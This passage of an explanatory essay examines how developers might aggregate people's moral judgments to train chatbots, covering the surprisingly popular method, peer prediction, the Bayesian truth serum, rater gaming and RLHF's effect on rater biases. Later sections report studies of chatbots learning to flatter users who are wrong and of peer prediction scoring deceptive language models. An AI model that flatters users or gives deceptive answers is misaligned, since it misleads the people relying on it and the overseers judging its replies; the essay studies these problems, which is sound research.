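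The method looks more promising if the right judgment is the one people would endorse on reflection. Raters who have already thought hard about a question know what they concluded, and they may remember starting with the majority's view. That would help them predict what others will say, much like the people who know about Harrisburg. But the method can't tell these raters apart from people with a hidden prejudice. Researchers would have to check whether the racist 20% kept their view after hearing the best objections to it.

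If correctness is relative to a community, a view that 80% of its members reject probably doesn't fit its standards, so if the surprisingly popular method selected the racist card, the result would be plainly wrong. A minority of 45% could still be right if the majority was misapplying the community's own principles.

A cautious developer could split the question. Raters could vote on whether bereaved parents generally want to talk about their child and predict one another's answers, because the method handles factual questions like this well. Surprising votes may mean very little on the separate question of whether the friend's comfort should outweigh the user's own embarrassment.

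### When raters misjudge one another

Even on suitable questions, the method depends on raters making reasonable predictions about how others will answer. People tend to expect others to agree with them. In the studies of state capitals, participants who thought a statement was true predicted that 73% of others would agree, while those who thought it was false predicted that 49% of others would call it true. Dermatologists who judged a lesion malignant expected 79% of their colleagues to agree, while those who judged it benign expected only 34% to call it malignant. McCoy notes that this is reasonable up to a point, because your own opinion is some evidence of what other people think. The model predicts this pattern, and the two groups' predictions in the grief example differ for the same reason.

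The method can fail when people who know something forget that others don't, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge. If the 45% who choose "Saying Her Name" think it is obvious, they might predict that 80% of raters will choose it. The average prediction then rises from 32% to 51%, which is above the card's actual 45%, so the method selects "Gentle Distraction". In this example, the method fails once the minority's average prediction exceeds about 67%. This could be common with moral views, since people who feel strongly that something is wrong often find it hard to believe that others can't see it.

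Careless predictions can also change the result. In the general knowledge study, 56% of individual predictions were within ten points of an even split, presumably in part because many people didn't know what to predict. If just over a quarter of the raters in the racism example typed 50% without thinking, and the rest predicted 10% as before, the average prediction would exceed 20%. The racist card would then lose, which is the right outcome, but only because some raters were careless.

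Raters could also cheat by entering false predictions. Suppose honest predictions for the racist card would average 22%, and the card would narrowly lose. If its supporters enter 0% instead of the 30% they actually expect, the average falls to 16% and the card wins. Prelec and colleagues recommend discouraging this with the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring rule that rewards both accurate predictions and surprisingly common answers. Paying for accuracy might also make people think harder about what others believe, but they still wouldn't know the opinions that others hide.

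### Has anyone tried it on moral questions?

Apparently no one has published a test of the surprisingly popular method on ethical questions or statements of value. Prelec and colleagues came close when they asked participants in the art study to give each work a thumbs up or down and predict how others would respond, but they left those answers out of their analysis. They also suggest using the method for panel decisions about artistic or scientific merit, and for disputes in law or history. It would be hard to prove the method wrong on such questions, so its success with state capitals is only limited support for using it there.

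Marking student essays is perhaps the closest task to a value question that researchers have tried. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) includes a variant of the method among several ways to combine marks from three AI models. The paper treats those results as exploratory because the variant departs from the original formula, and it notes that averaging helps little when markers share the same biases. Researchers can compare essay marks with those that human examiners gave, but they have no similar record for moral verdicts.

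Researchers could still test the method on moral questions by asking a few hundred people to vote on pairs of values and predict the result, then repeating the vote after a month of reflection. If opinion tended to move towards the answers that had been surprisingly popular, that would be evidence that the method can detect what people would endorse on reflection. The researchers should include some repugnant cards among the pairs and report how often the method selected them. They should also compare pairs that depend on a fact, like the two cards about grief, with pairs that don't, because a method that tracks evidence should do much better on the factual ones.

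## Can raters be rewarded for honest moral judgments when no answer key exists?

A rater who earns a fixed amount for each pair of values cards makes the most money per hour by clicking "yes" without reading. A rater who does read may still give the respectable answer, for instance by calling "Saying Her Name" the wiser card while privately thinking that the grieving friend should move on. An employer can catch careless photo labellers by including some photos whose correct labels it already knows. This check wasn't possible for the moral graph's comparison of discipline and curiosity, because nobody has the correct answer.

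The problem also arises outside moral questions. Staff at the news site Slashdot noticed that some users who moderated comments were rating them faster than anyone could read them, and called this "vote dumping". *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives this example and presents a way to pay raters for honesty by comparing them only with one another.

### Why not pay people to agree?

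The obvious way to reward raters is to pay a bonus when their answers match other people's. In 2013, the economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber published a method that deliberately does this. Participants read about a situation, such as one person deciding how to split money with a stranger, and rate how socially appropriate each choice would be on a four-point scale. They can earn a bonus if their rating matches the most common one in their group. Someone who sees nothing wrong with keeping all the money, but expects the others to disapprove, should therefore rate that choice as inappropriate.

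This is an advantage for Krupka and Weber because they want to measure the social norm, meaning what people jointly recognise as acceptable. A developer might also want to know that, for example to keep a chatbot from shocking people. But the bonus would distort a survey about wisdom. Suppose 60 of 100 raters think discipline is wiser, 40 think curiosity is, and everyone can guess which side is larger. All 100 then have a reason to answer "discipline", and if they do, the developer never learns that 40 disagreed.

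### Peer prediction

Miller and colleagues ask each rater only for their own judgment, use it to forecast what another rater will say, and pay the first rater according to how accurate the forecast is. Their worked example is about product reviews, but the same numbers apply to values cards.

Suppose half of GPT-4's stories describe a real gain in wisdom, and 85% of careful raters say yes to these. The other half don't, but 45% of careful raters say yes to them anyway. A rater called Nadia reads one story and honestly thinks the answer is no. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is one of the good stories falls from 50% to 21.4%. The chance that the next rater says yes is then

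0.214 × 0.85 + 0.786 × 0.45 = 0.54

So even after deciding that the answer is no, Nadia should expect the next rater to say yes. If the researchers paid her for matching that rater, she would lie and say yes.

Under peer prediction, the researchers do this calculation for her. If she reports no, they forecast a 54% chance that the other rater says yes. If she reports yes, they forecast 71%. Her score is

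score = ln(the probability that the forecast gave to the other rater's actual answer)

| Nadia reports | Score if the other rater says yes | Score if the other rater says no | Her expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (honest) | ln 0.54 = −0.62 | ln 0.46 = −0.78 | −0.69 |
| Yes | ln 0.71 = −0.34 | ln 0.29 = −1.24 | −0.75 |

The expected scores use Nadia's real belief that there is a 54% chance of a yes. Honesty earns the highest expected score because a logarithmic score is highest on average when the forecast matches a person's real beliefs, and only an honest report gives the researchers that forecast. Adding the same amount to every score makes all the payments positive without changing which answer pays best.

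The researchers can also multiply the scores to make careful reading worthwhile, but this could be expensive. In the example, a rater who reads every story and answers honestly averages −0.632, while one who always says yes without reading averages −0.656. If reading a story takes 20 cents' worth of a rater's time, each point has to be worth more than $8 to make up for that time. The best and worst scores for a single answer would then differ by over $7, and most of that difference would be luck. Miller and colleagues suggest scoring each rater against several others and paying the average, which removes some of the luck.

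### The Bayesian truth serum

Peer prediction also requires the researchers to know the 85%, the 45% and the share of good stories before they start. They might estimate these figures from past ratings of restaurants or films, but a new set of moral questions has no such history. Drazen Prelec, who later helped to develop the surprisingly popular method, found a way around this in 2004. Raters give their own answer and also predict how everyone else will answer. As Neville and Williams (2025), in *Does Truth Pay?*, set it out, the score for one question has two parts:

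score = ln(actual share / predicted share) + α × the sum, over all answers, of actual share × ln(own prediction / actual share)

In the first part, the actual share is the proportion of raters who gave the same answer as this rater. The predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for that answer (multiply the n predictions together and take the nth root). This part is positive if the answer was more common than people predicted. The second part is zero if the rater predicted the vote perfectly and negative otherwise, and α sets its weight.

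Suppose 100 raters compare discipline and curiosity, and 40 choose discipline. The geometric means of their predictions are 30% for discipline and 68% for curiosity (these don't have to add up to 100%). A rater called Omar chose discipline and predicted an even split. With α set to 1, his score is

first part: ln(0.40 / 0.30) = 0.29

second part: 0.40 × ln(0.50 / 0.40) + 0.60 × ln(0.50 / 0.60) = −0.02

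total: 0.27

If Omar had said curiosity and made the same prediction, the first part of his score would have been ln(0.60 / 0.68) = −0.13, for a total of −0.15. He did better by giving the minority answer, because it was more popular than people predicted.

Omar has to choose before he knows the votes, though. If he treats his own opinion as some evidence of other people's, as McCoy thought reasonable, he should expect more votes for discipline than someone who favours curiosity would. He should therefore think the average prediction for discipline is too low, so his true opinion is the answer he should think most likely to be surprisingly common.

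### What the raters have to believe

This argument assumes that raters share a prior, meaning that before consulting their own reactions they all have the same expectations about how opinions are distributed. Anyone who gives the same answer as Omar should then draw the same conclusion he does about everyone else's opinions.

People often know that their moral views are unusual. Suppose Omar grew up in a strict religious community and is sure that only 20% of raters will choose discipline, while the average predictions will be 30% for discipline and 68% for curiosity, as before. He then expects the first part to be ln(0.20 / 0.30) = −0.41 if he honestly chooses discipline and ln(0.80 / 0.68) = 0.16 if he says curiosity. The bonus gives him a reason to lie, even though a simple majority vote already discards the answers of minorities like his.

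Peer prediction has the same weakness. If Nadia knows something about the other raters that the researchers don't, she may prefer to misreport so that the researchers' forecast comes closer to her own. Miller and colleagues suggest letting raters report such background beliefs separately, preferably before they see the item. They also discuss the economist Canice Prendergast's model of "Yes Men", employees who have their own opinion and some idea of what the boss thinks. If employees are scored against the boss, no scoring rule can recover only their own opinion. A rater who thinks a card is shallow but can tell that most people will love it is in much the same position.

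Even when raters share a prior, they can all score higher by giving the same uninformative answer than by being honest. In Nadia's example, if everybody always says yes, each rater scores −0.34 every time, compared with an average of −0.63 when everybody is honest. A rater who said no while the others said yes would score −0.62, so always saying yes is an equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can do better by changing strategy alone.

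Miller and colleagues propose that raters fund one another's payments, which fixes the total so that they can't all gain by colluding. But raters who always said yes would still avoid the work of reading. The Bayesian truth serum has the same problem. If everyone chooses curiosity and predicts that everyone will, both parts of the score are zero, which is also the average for an honest crowd when α is set to 1.

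### Does the truth serum work on people?

Some tests of the serum have used questions for which researchers know what honest answers look like. If a thousand people report the result of a coin flip and 700 say heads, some of them are almost certainly lying. Neville and Williams cite a large experiment with coin flips and dice rolls that supported the method. With moral opinions, researchers can see whether the serum changes people's answers, but the new answers aren't necessarily more honest.

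In 2021, the philosopher Philipp Schoenegger tested the serum on seven items from experimental philosophy, which uses surveys to study people's philosophical views. The items included whether torture is permissible and whether someone is morally responsible for an act. About half of the 402 participants received ordinary pay. The rest read that an algorithm developed by MIT researchers would score how truthful they were, and that the top third would get a £1 bonus. The two groups' answers differed significantly on four of the seven items, but not in any consistent direction.

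Schoenegger and Verheyen (2022), in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, repeated the experiment as a registered report, a study whose plan reviewers accept before the data come in. They randomly assigned 706 people in the UK to four groups:

| Group | Chance of a £1 bonus | When they predicted others' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pay | None | After answering all seven items |
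| Extra money | Top third for "quality" | After answering all seven items |
| Predictions only | None | Alongside each item |
| Truth serum | Top third for truthfulness | Alongside each item |

The second and third groups were there to test whether any effect came from the money or from thinking about other people's opinions. But the truth serum group didn't differ significantly from the ordinary pay group on any item, so the replication failed. One item narrowly missed the threshold of 0.007, with a p-value of 0.007006. Schoenegger and Verheyen did find a few differences between the other groups, and took these as weak evidence that making predictions changes people's answers.

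Those differences are probably noise. The main test in both studies treated one group's answers as an exact benchmark, although they came from a sample of fewer than 200 people. With two groups of similar size, this roughly doubles the test statistic when there is no real effect. The chance of a false alarm on each comparison then rises from the intended 0.7% to about 18%. Schoenegger and Verheyen found six significant differences in 42 comparisons, where seven or eight false alarms would be normal. Tests that allowed for noise in both groups found no significant differences. In the 2021 study, the chance of a false alarm was about 10% per item instead of 0.1%. Four out of seven is still more than luck would usually produce, but a more suitable test found differences on only two items.

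Neville and Williams tested whether the serum makes people admit to opinions that others might condemn. Their 877 participants, from six English-speaking countries, rated ten statements from 1 to 5, such as "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups". One group received ordinary pay. The other two read about the truth-telling algorithm and could earn a bonus in each of the survey's two parts by scoring in the top half. One of these groups received its first bonus between the parts, to show that the bonuses were real. All three groups also predicted other people's answers.

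The serum lowered agreement with the statements, although Neville and Williams had expected it to raise agreement. On a scale from 10 to 50, average agreement was 25.0 with ordinary pay, 23.1 with the serum, and 22.9 with the serum and the early bonus. The difference between ordinary pay and the serum is about a third of a standard deviation. The early bonus made no detectable difference.

One explanation is that participants tried harder to look good because they had just read that an algorithm would examine their answers. If so, the serum produced more of the respectable answers it was supposed to prevent. Another is that participants became more honest, and that people's considered views are less prejudiced than their first reactions. Neville and Williams also concede that they may have misjudged which answers were embarrassing. In a young, educated sample, agreeing that younger people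 are usually more productive at work may be the conventional answer. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right because nobody knows what the participants really thought.

None of these participants learned how the score worked, so the experiments mostly tested whether people respond to being told that honesty pays. A professional rater who worked under the score for months might learn which answers earn bonuses, and a single survey can't show what would happen then. For now, developers have little reason to expect the serum to make moral judgments more honest.

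### Peer prediction between language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to language models, which can do the forecasting themselves. Several models answer the same question. A separate model, here called the predictor, estimates how likely one model's answer is before and after reading another's. For each such comparison, the model whose answer the predictor read receives

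score = ln P(target's answer, given this answer) − ln P(target's answer)

If the predictor gave the target's answer a 20% chance beforehand and a 40% chance afterwards, the score is ln 2, or 0.69. If the estimate fell to 10%, the score is −0.69. Real answers run to hundreds of words, so the probabilities are tiny, but the calculation is the same. Qiu and colleagues reason that a model that understands a tricky problem can help the predictor guess both the right answer and other models' likely mistakes, while one that doesn't can't help predict a better answer than its own.

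To test peer prediction as a training signal, researchers first trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Then they trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer prediction score. The model regained most of its lost accuracy, even though the predictor had only 135 million parameters. Training on direct verdicts about which answers were good worked less well, even when the verdicts came from a model with 7 billion parameters.

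Weak predictors could also evaluate much stronger models. A model that judged answers directly did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction got better at separating honest from deceptive answers as the size gap widened, and still worked when the models were more than 100 times the size of the predictor. Qiu and colleagues compare the predictor to a juror. A juror who can't solve the case alone relies more on the witness, so a lie does more damage to the juror's predictions and reduces the liar's reward more.

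Weak predictors are not necessarily the best choice for every purpose. On individual questions, the correlation between score and correctness was 0.19 with a half-billion-parameter predictor and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one, so the stronger predictor tended to reward wrong answers. A 7-billion-parameter model that judged the answers directly did better than either, with a correlation of 0.24.

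Qiu and colleagues could discover all this because their questions came from standard tests of subjects like mathematics and medicine, which have answer keys. They left the keys out of the scoring, then used them to check the scores. Across topics within a field, average scores correlated with average accuracy at 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Without a key, the humanities scores would have looked just as meaningful as the mathematics ones. Moral questions have no key, so a developer who trained a model on such scores couldn't tell whether higher scores went with better answers, as in biology, or with worse ones, as in general knowledge.

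The makeup of the group also matters. In one test with four models, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least two models were deceptive. Using a much smaller predictor mostly avoided this. Something similar could happen on moral questions without any deception, because models that learned from much the same text may share a mistaken view, and each one's answer would then help to predict the others'.

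The mathematical guarantee also assumes a shared prior. Qiu and colleagues prove a second version for participants and predictors who start with different expectations, provided there are many of them, they come from the same population and their expectations don't differ too much. This helps with people like Omar only if enough of them take part.

### When the longer card always wins

All these schemes reward answers that carry information about other people's answers. They work as intended only if that information comes from thinking about the question. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) point out that students who grade one another's essays can see length, formatting and grammatical errors at a glance. If the students all grade by length, their grades will agree closely.

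Some newer schemes can remove the reward for always giving the same answer. They pay raters for their agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, which is the numerator of kappa. Suppose two raters choose the wiser card from each of many pairs. If both are careful, they agree 65% of the time, roughly as people did on everyday dilemmas in Shafiei and colleagues' study. The longer card is on the left in half of the pairs.

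| What both raters do | Agreement | Chance agreement | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the card on the left | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Think carefully | 65% | 50% | 0.15 |
| Choose the longer card | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

Choosing by length pays more than three times as much as thinking and takes no effort. Raters don't have to conspire to start doing it. If length is unrelated to what careful raters choose, even a rater who enjoys thinking gains by switching to length once about 23% of the other raters have switched. The real threshold could be lower, since raters already respond to style.

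Gao and colleagues prove that no payment scheme can rule out raters profiting from reporting a statement's length instead of judging its wisdom, if the scheme relies only on their reports and doesn't need to know in advance how opinions are distributed. Suppose such a scheme can elicit two patterns of reports, and the first pays at least as well as the second. Raters might produce the first pattern by looking at length and the second by thinking carefully. The reports alone don't show which method they used, so raters may earn at least as much by reporting length. If thinking takes effort, they are strictly better off reporting length.

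The proof shows that such situations exist, not that raters will always end up in them. Gao and colleagues cite three experiments in which people reported truthfully under peer prediction and one in which they settled on uninformative answers.

Miller and colleagues suggest asking about separate qualities, such as a restaurant's food, decor and service, so that impressions of one don't distort reports about another. Raters of values cards could say how well written each card is before saying which is wiser. This would help raters who accidentally confuse good writing with wisdom, but it wouldn't stop anyone from answering both questions based on length.

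Gao and colleagues propose checking some answers against those of a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant, and paying a flat amount for the rest. Suppose a rater earns $1 for matching the evaluator on a checked pair, and careful thought takes 6 cents' worth of time. If careful raters match the evaluator 80% of the time and raters who go by length match 50%, careful thought earns an extra 30 cents per checked pair. The researchers must then check at least 6/30, or 20%, of the pairs to make up for the rater's time. In every scheme Gao and colleagues examined, replacing the flat payment with peer prediction requires at least as many checks to make honesty the most rewarding outcome for everyone. With peer prediction, the checks would also have to outweigh what raters can earn by coordinating with one another.

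For moral questions, somebody has to choose the trusted evaluator. If careful raters match an ethicist only 60% of the time, because thoughtful people disagree about hard cases, careful thought earns them only 10 cents per checked pair, and the researchers must check 60% of the pairs to make it worthwhile. If the ethicist also tends to prefer longer cards, so that choosing the longer card matches 60% of the time too, raters will earn no more by thinking carefully than by going by length, however many pairs the researchers check.

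Researchers could instead use check pairs whose answer hardly anyone would dispute, such as a card about listening to a frightened person and one about humiliating them. In some of these pairs, the worse card should be longer and warmer, so that raters who go by length or tone choose wrongly. But raters who learned to recognise the check pairs could think about those and choose the longer card everywhere else.

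## What do the raters' errors do to a model trained on their judgments?

Raters who always choose the longer card can add many wrong answers to a developer's data. How much these errors harm the trained model depends on whether they favor different kinds of cards or the same kind.

### From a choice to a score

For the earlier question of how to support a friend whose daughter died, raters choose between a reply that suggests talking about the daughter and one that suggests an outing as a distraction. A developer collects thousands of such choices on many questions and uses them to train a reward model, a second model that scores any reply.

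Developers usually link scores to choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

probability that a rater chooses A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of one point makes it 73%, and a lead of two points makes it 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

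The chatbot then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring replies more likely. This whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People never read most of these replies, so a mistake in the scores can shape the chatbot without anyone noticing.

### Random errors and shared errors

Suppose the advice to talk about the daughter is wiser, and 70% of careful raters would choose it. Suppose also that misreadings and stray clicks reverse 20% of the labels at random. The wiser reply then gets this share of the labels:

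0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.62

When random reversals cut the leading statement's share of judgments from 70% to 62%, its lead in score falls from ln(0.70 / 0.30) = 0.85 to ln(0.62 / 0.38) = 0.49. It still wins, and would at any rate of random reversal below 50%, but the developer needs about three times as many labels for the same confidence in the result.

Now suppose nobody misclicks, but the wiser reply is plain and the other one is polished. If both replies gave the same advice, 79% of raters would choose the polished one, a lead of 1.34 points. The wiser reply still gains 0.85 points for its content, so it trails by 0.49, and only 38% of raters choose it.

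| Labels collected | Chance that the majority favours the wiser reply, with random reversals | Same chance, with a shared liking for polish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 38% |
| 11 | 80% | 20% |
| 101 | 99% | 1% |

The labels split 62 to 38 in both cases, so a developer can't tell from the split alone whether the winning reply is the wiser one. Collecting more labels increases certainty in the right order in the first case and in the wrong order in the second.

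Polish may also be easier for a reward model to learn than wisdom, because polish looks much the same in every reply, while the wise thing to say depends on the question. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from web design. A reward model trained on people's judgments of how web pages looked gave the higher score to a page with a stronger layout, although some of that page's buttons were broken.

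### Why optimisation makes matters worse

Raters' shared liking for polish might do little lasting harm, because a chatbot can learn to give wise advice in polished prose. In the example, a wise and polished reply would score highest, 2.19 points above a plain reply that recommends the outing. The damage is greater when raters overrate something a wise reply can't include. A chatbot can't tell people they treated a friend badly and also assure them they did nothing wrong, and people tend to give higher marks to the reply that excuses them.

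Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what training does with such a preference. In their model, training rewards high scores but penalises the chatbot for drifting from its original behaviour. A number, β, sets how hard the training pushes for high scores. If every flattering reply has the same lead over every honest one, their result reduces to

new odds of flattery = old odds × e^(β × lead)

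Suppose the chatbot at first flatters 20% of users who are in the wrong, and 73% of raters choose a flattering reply over an honest one, which is a lead of one point.

| Strength of training (β) | Share of these users the chatbot flatters |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 65% |
| 4 | 93% |

At the strongest setting, the chatbot flatters people more often than the raters chose flattery. More than a quarter of the raters preferred honesty, but the chatbot's behaviour barely reflects their preference.

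Shapira and colleagues note that the effect nearly vanishes if the original chatbot is confident enough in its knowledge to ignore the user's opinion. But this protects against strong training only if the original chatbot very rarely flatters users. At a β of 4, an original flattery rate of 1% would rise to 36%.

Average scores can also mislead. Suppose most flattering replies are clumsy and score worse than honest ones, but one reply in 20 is subtle flattery that outscores everything else. A developer who compares the averages will conclude that the reward model favours honesty. Some systems write several replies and show the user only the highest-scoring one. The subtle flattery would win 56% of the time with 16 replies to choose from, and 96% of the time with 64.

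The strength of raters' preferences also matters, not just how often they prefer flattery. If flattery wins 60–40 in nine comparisons and loses 99–1 in a tenth, the one heavy loss outweighs the nine narrow wins, and honest replies come out slightly ahead on average. Raters' strong dislike of the worst flattery can therefore partly make up for their weakness for the milder kind. But harder training would still tend to remove the tenth kind of flattery and keep the other nine.

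### Does this happen in practice?

Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sharma and others that connected flattery with human feedback. People were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs, even after the researchers controlled for truthfulness and other qualities. In 2025, OpenAI blamed a lapse in its models' behaviour on giving too much weight to short-term preference signals.

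To measure how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each question, a language model wrote 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The researchers scored all the replies with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the false replies that agreed with the user scored higher on average. When the researchers selected the highest-scoring reply from a set, using a larger set increased agreement with the user on these questions and reduced it on the others.

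Reward models therefore favoured the correction on most questions, and optimisation helped on those questions. But the test needs questions with known answers, so nobody could run it on moral ones.

Sodhi and colleagues compared two reward models at OpenAI. One was trained on the judgments of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users, and the other on the judgments of people who knew the company's policies well. They trained a language model to write grading criteria that reproduced each reward model's choices. The criteria from the ordinary users' model favoured replies that accepted the user's premise and sounded confident, and rewarded concrete output "even if minor inaccuracies" were present. Those from the experts' model gave more weight to accuracy and penalised invented details.

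The researchers warn that training on the ordinary users' judgments could increase flattery and confident mistakes, but they didn't train a chatbot to test this. The two groups also judged different prompts and replies, so differences between the people may explain only part of the difference in their judgments.

### When raters disagree on principle

Raters sometimes split into groups that favour opposite answers, which is neither noise nor a shared bias. Suppose someone asks whether to leave an unhappy marriage. Half the raters think the chatbot should say yes, and half think it should say no. Each rater gives 10 points to the answer they favour, 0 to the opposite one, and 6 to a reply that lists some considerations and recommends a counsellor. Yes and no average 5 points each and the third reply averages 6, so training pushes the chatbot towards a reply that no rater thought was best.

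This may be a decent compromise, since every rater finds it tolerable and the user can still choose. It works less well where a middle course makes little sense. For example, a vague reminder that the user is talking to an AI would probably satisfy neither side in the psychiatrists' dispute about boundaries.

The Bradley–Terry formula gives each reply a single score, so a 50–50 split between two committed camps produces the same scores as a 50–50 split among people who don't care.

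The question about polygyny in Senegal shows how this can happen in real data. Hitzig and colleagues shortened their dataset by keeping, for each prompt, up to four highly rated criteria that seemed compatible. The criteria kept for this prompt are to give the economic advantages, use a neutral tone and mention gender equality. A participant who wanted only economics would get a topic they may have wanted left out, while one who wanted the reply to point out patriarchal power would get only a brief mention of equality. Both might accept this, but the average ratings don't show whether they would. The researchers acknowledge that when preferences are split, a model may have no single stable target to learn.

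### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy for disagreements of principle is to keep the whole distribution of answers. A developer could record how much support each answer has in each group, then train a chatbot to describe the main views or give it different defaults for different users. OpenAI mentions multiple defaults as a possible direction for future work.

Keeping each group's answers separate takes more raters, because each group needs enough people to show its views clearly. In Hitzig and colleagues' dataset, an average of about 17 people rated the criteria for each prompt. With 17 raters, a view that half the population holds would get between 38% and 62% support about two-thirds of the time, and the uncertainty would be larger within subgroups. A chatbot that adapts to each user's group could also tell people what they already believe. If every group likes polish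 or flattery, separating their answers won't remove that bias.

A developer could instead choose the raters more carefully. Sodhi and colleagues' experts seem to have cared more about accuracy than ordinary users did, but the experts had quirks too. Their reward model, according to its criteria, tolerated a reply in the wrong language if the reply read naturally enough. Shapira and colleagues suspect that flattery gets worse when the person who asks a question also judges the replies, because that person may hold the mistaken belief in the question. Having someone else judge the replies would be a simple precaution, though the researchers haven't tested it. Paying raters by peer prediction wouldn't remove a bias that they all share.

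Raters might do better if they judged only easy cases. Schuster and Kilov describe how this works for face recognition. People struggle to identify a blurred face but can label clear photographs of the same person. A computer that learns from those labels can then recognise the blurred face better than people can. The developers of Delphi, an early system for answering moral questions, trained it on ordinary people's moral judgments in the hope of a similar result.

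Schuster and Kilov doubt that the method extends to moral controversies. The analogy does seem weak, because a blurred photograph shows the same face as a clear one, but a dispute about abortion isn't a blurred version of a case everyone agrees on. Raters who all condemn robbery give a model little guidance on how to weigh autonomy against the value of a fetus's life.

Experts could also write a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model uses to grade replies. Anyone can read a rubric and object to it, which is an advantage over a reward model. But the rubric will contain its writers' mistakes, and experts who disagree will write different rubrics. A chatbot can also learn to satisfy the criteria superficially. Hitzig and colleagues warn that training on rubric scores could produce wordy replies that read like checklists.

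The grading can go wrong even when the criterion is clear. In one of their examples, a parent asks for help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. One criterion from the crowd required the reply to affirm that same-sex relationships are as legitimate as heterosexual ones. A GPT-5 model received the point, although its reply never affirms this and leaves a blank for the family's own belief.

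Developers can correct for a bias they know about. In the flattery example, taking one point off the score of every flattering reply would keep the rate of flattery at its original 20%. Shapira and colleagues prove that such a penalty, set at the right size, prevents any increase in flattery while changing the trained model as little as possible. They haven't tested the penalty in training, and it would need a reliable way to detect flattery. A chatbot might learn to flatter people by leaving out awkward facts, which is harder to spot than open agreement. The method also can't correct a bias that nobody has noticed.

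### What have developers done with public judgments?

Another remedy is to have the public help write principles instead of judging replies one by one. In 2023, the AI company Anthropic invited about 1,000 Americans to do this in Collective Constitutional AI, the earlier pol.is project that produced "The AI should be fun". In constitutional AI, a language model compares replies according to written principles, and its choices replace human labels. Klingefjord and colleagues explain that the collective version favoured principles with broad support across groups that usually disagreed, even if others had more total votes.

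The public doesn't compare replies in this system, so its preference for polish can't affect the labels directly. But the language model has to interpret the principles, and Klingefjord and colleagues, who propose a rival method, argue that many are too vague. One principle is to choose the response with "the most good qualities". To apply it, a model has to use its own idea of what is good, which it may have learned from human ratings.

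OpenAI has consulted the public about its Model Spec, reporting pilot studies with around 1,000 people in early 2025. In a study published that August, about 1,000 participants ranked replies, and OpenAI had a language model rank the same replies using the Spec as its guide. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on fairness, objectivity and honesty about uncertainty. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

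The 80% measures agreement between people and a model, so it doesn't measure how much people agreed with one another. If it refers to pairs of replies, and participants split 80–20 on every pair, two participants would have agreed only 68% of the time. OpenAI also notes that the model had already learned from data on human preferences, so it may have favoured popular replies for reasons that had little to do with the Spec.

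OpenAI didn't train a model directly on these rankings. Researchers and a language model used the disagreements to suggest changes to the Spec, and employees reviewed the suggestions. The company adopted some, postponed others and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. It didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that anyone at the company can propose changes, and that people from several departments approve the final version. This review can keep mistaken public judgments from reaching the chatbot, along with wise ones that the company finds inconvenient.

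In January 2026, Hitzig and colleagues, also at OpenAI, tested whether criteria from the public could predict people's choices. They had 982 people, 685 of them from the original study, rank new replies to 140 prompts. When two replies had different scores on the public's criteria, participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's average ranking on about 75% of pairs. Guessing would be right 50% of the time in both cases. The researchers see the scores mainly as a tool for diagnosing problems, and warn that using them as a training target could amplify biased or harmful criteria.

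On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced another new version of the Spec, organised around five values that include faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage criticising both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that privately decides what someone "really" wants. The second criticism matters for a chatbot that has learned which values are wiser, because it might steer a parent towards curiosity when the parent had asked for help with discipline.

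### Two ways to train on a moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues suggest two ways to turn a moral graph into a training signal, but they test neither in their paper. In the first, the chatbot writes several replies to a question. A language model identifies the context, such as advising someone in distress, and the developer looks up the highest-ranking values card for that context. Annotators or a language model then rate how well each reply follows the card. If the context changes during the conversation, a different card may apply.

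This method relies on raters twice. The people who built the graph must have put the right card at the top, and the annotators must recognise which replies follow it. The annotators' job is easier, because a card lists specific things to attend to and they don't have to decide whether those things are wise. But if the wrong card is at the top, even accurate annotators will train the chatbot to follow the wrong value.

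In the second method, a language model writes one reply for each card that applies in the context. The developer then pairs the replies and, in each pair, labels the one from the higher-ranking card as better. The developer trains a reward model on these pairs in the usual way.

Nobody has to rate the replies, but more of the graph has to be right, because every card's position affects the labels. In the earlier example with List, Explore and Critique, two votes determined the arrow from Explore to Critique. Reversing it would make Explore the top card, and only that change matters for the first method. In the second method, it would reverse the label on one of the three pairs and leave another tied, since List and Critique would then have equal scores. Ten cards would make 45 pairs, and the ranking would label even the pairs that no rater had compared.

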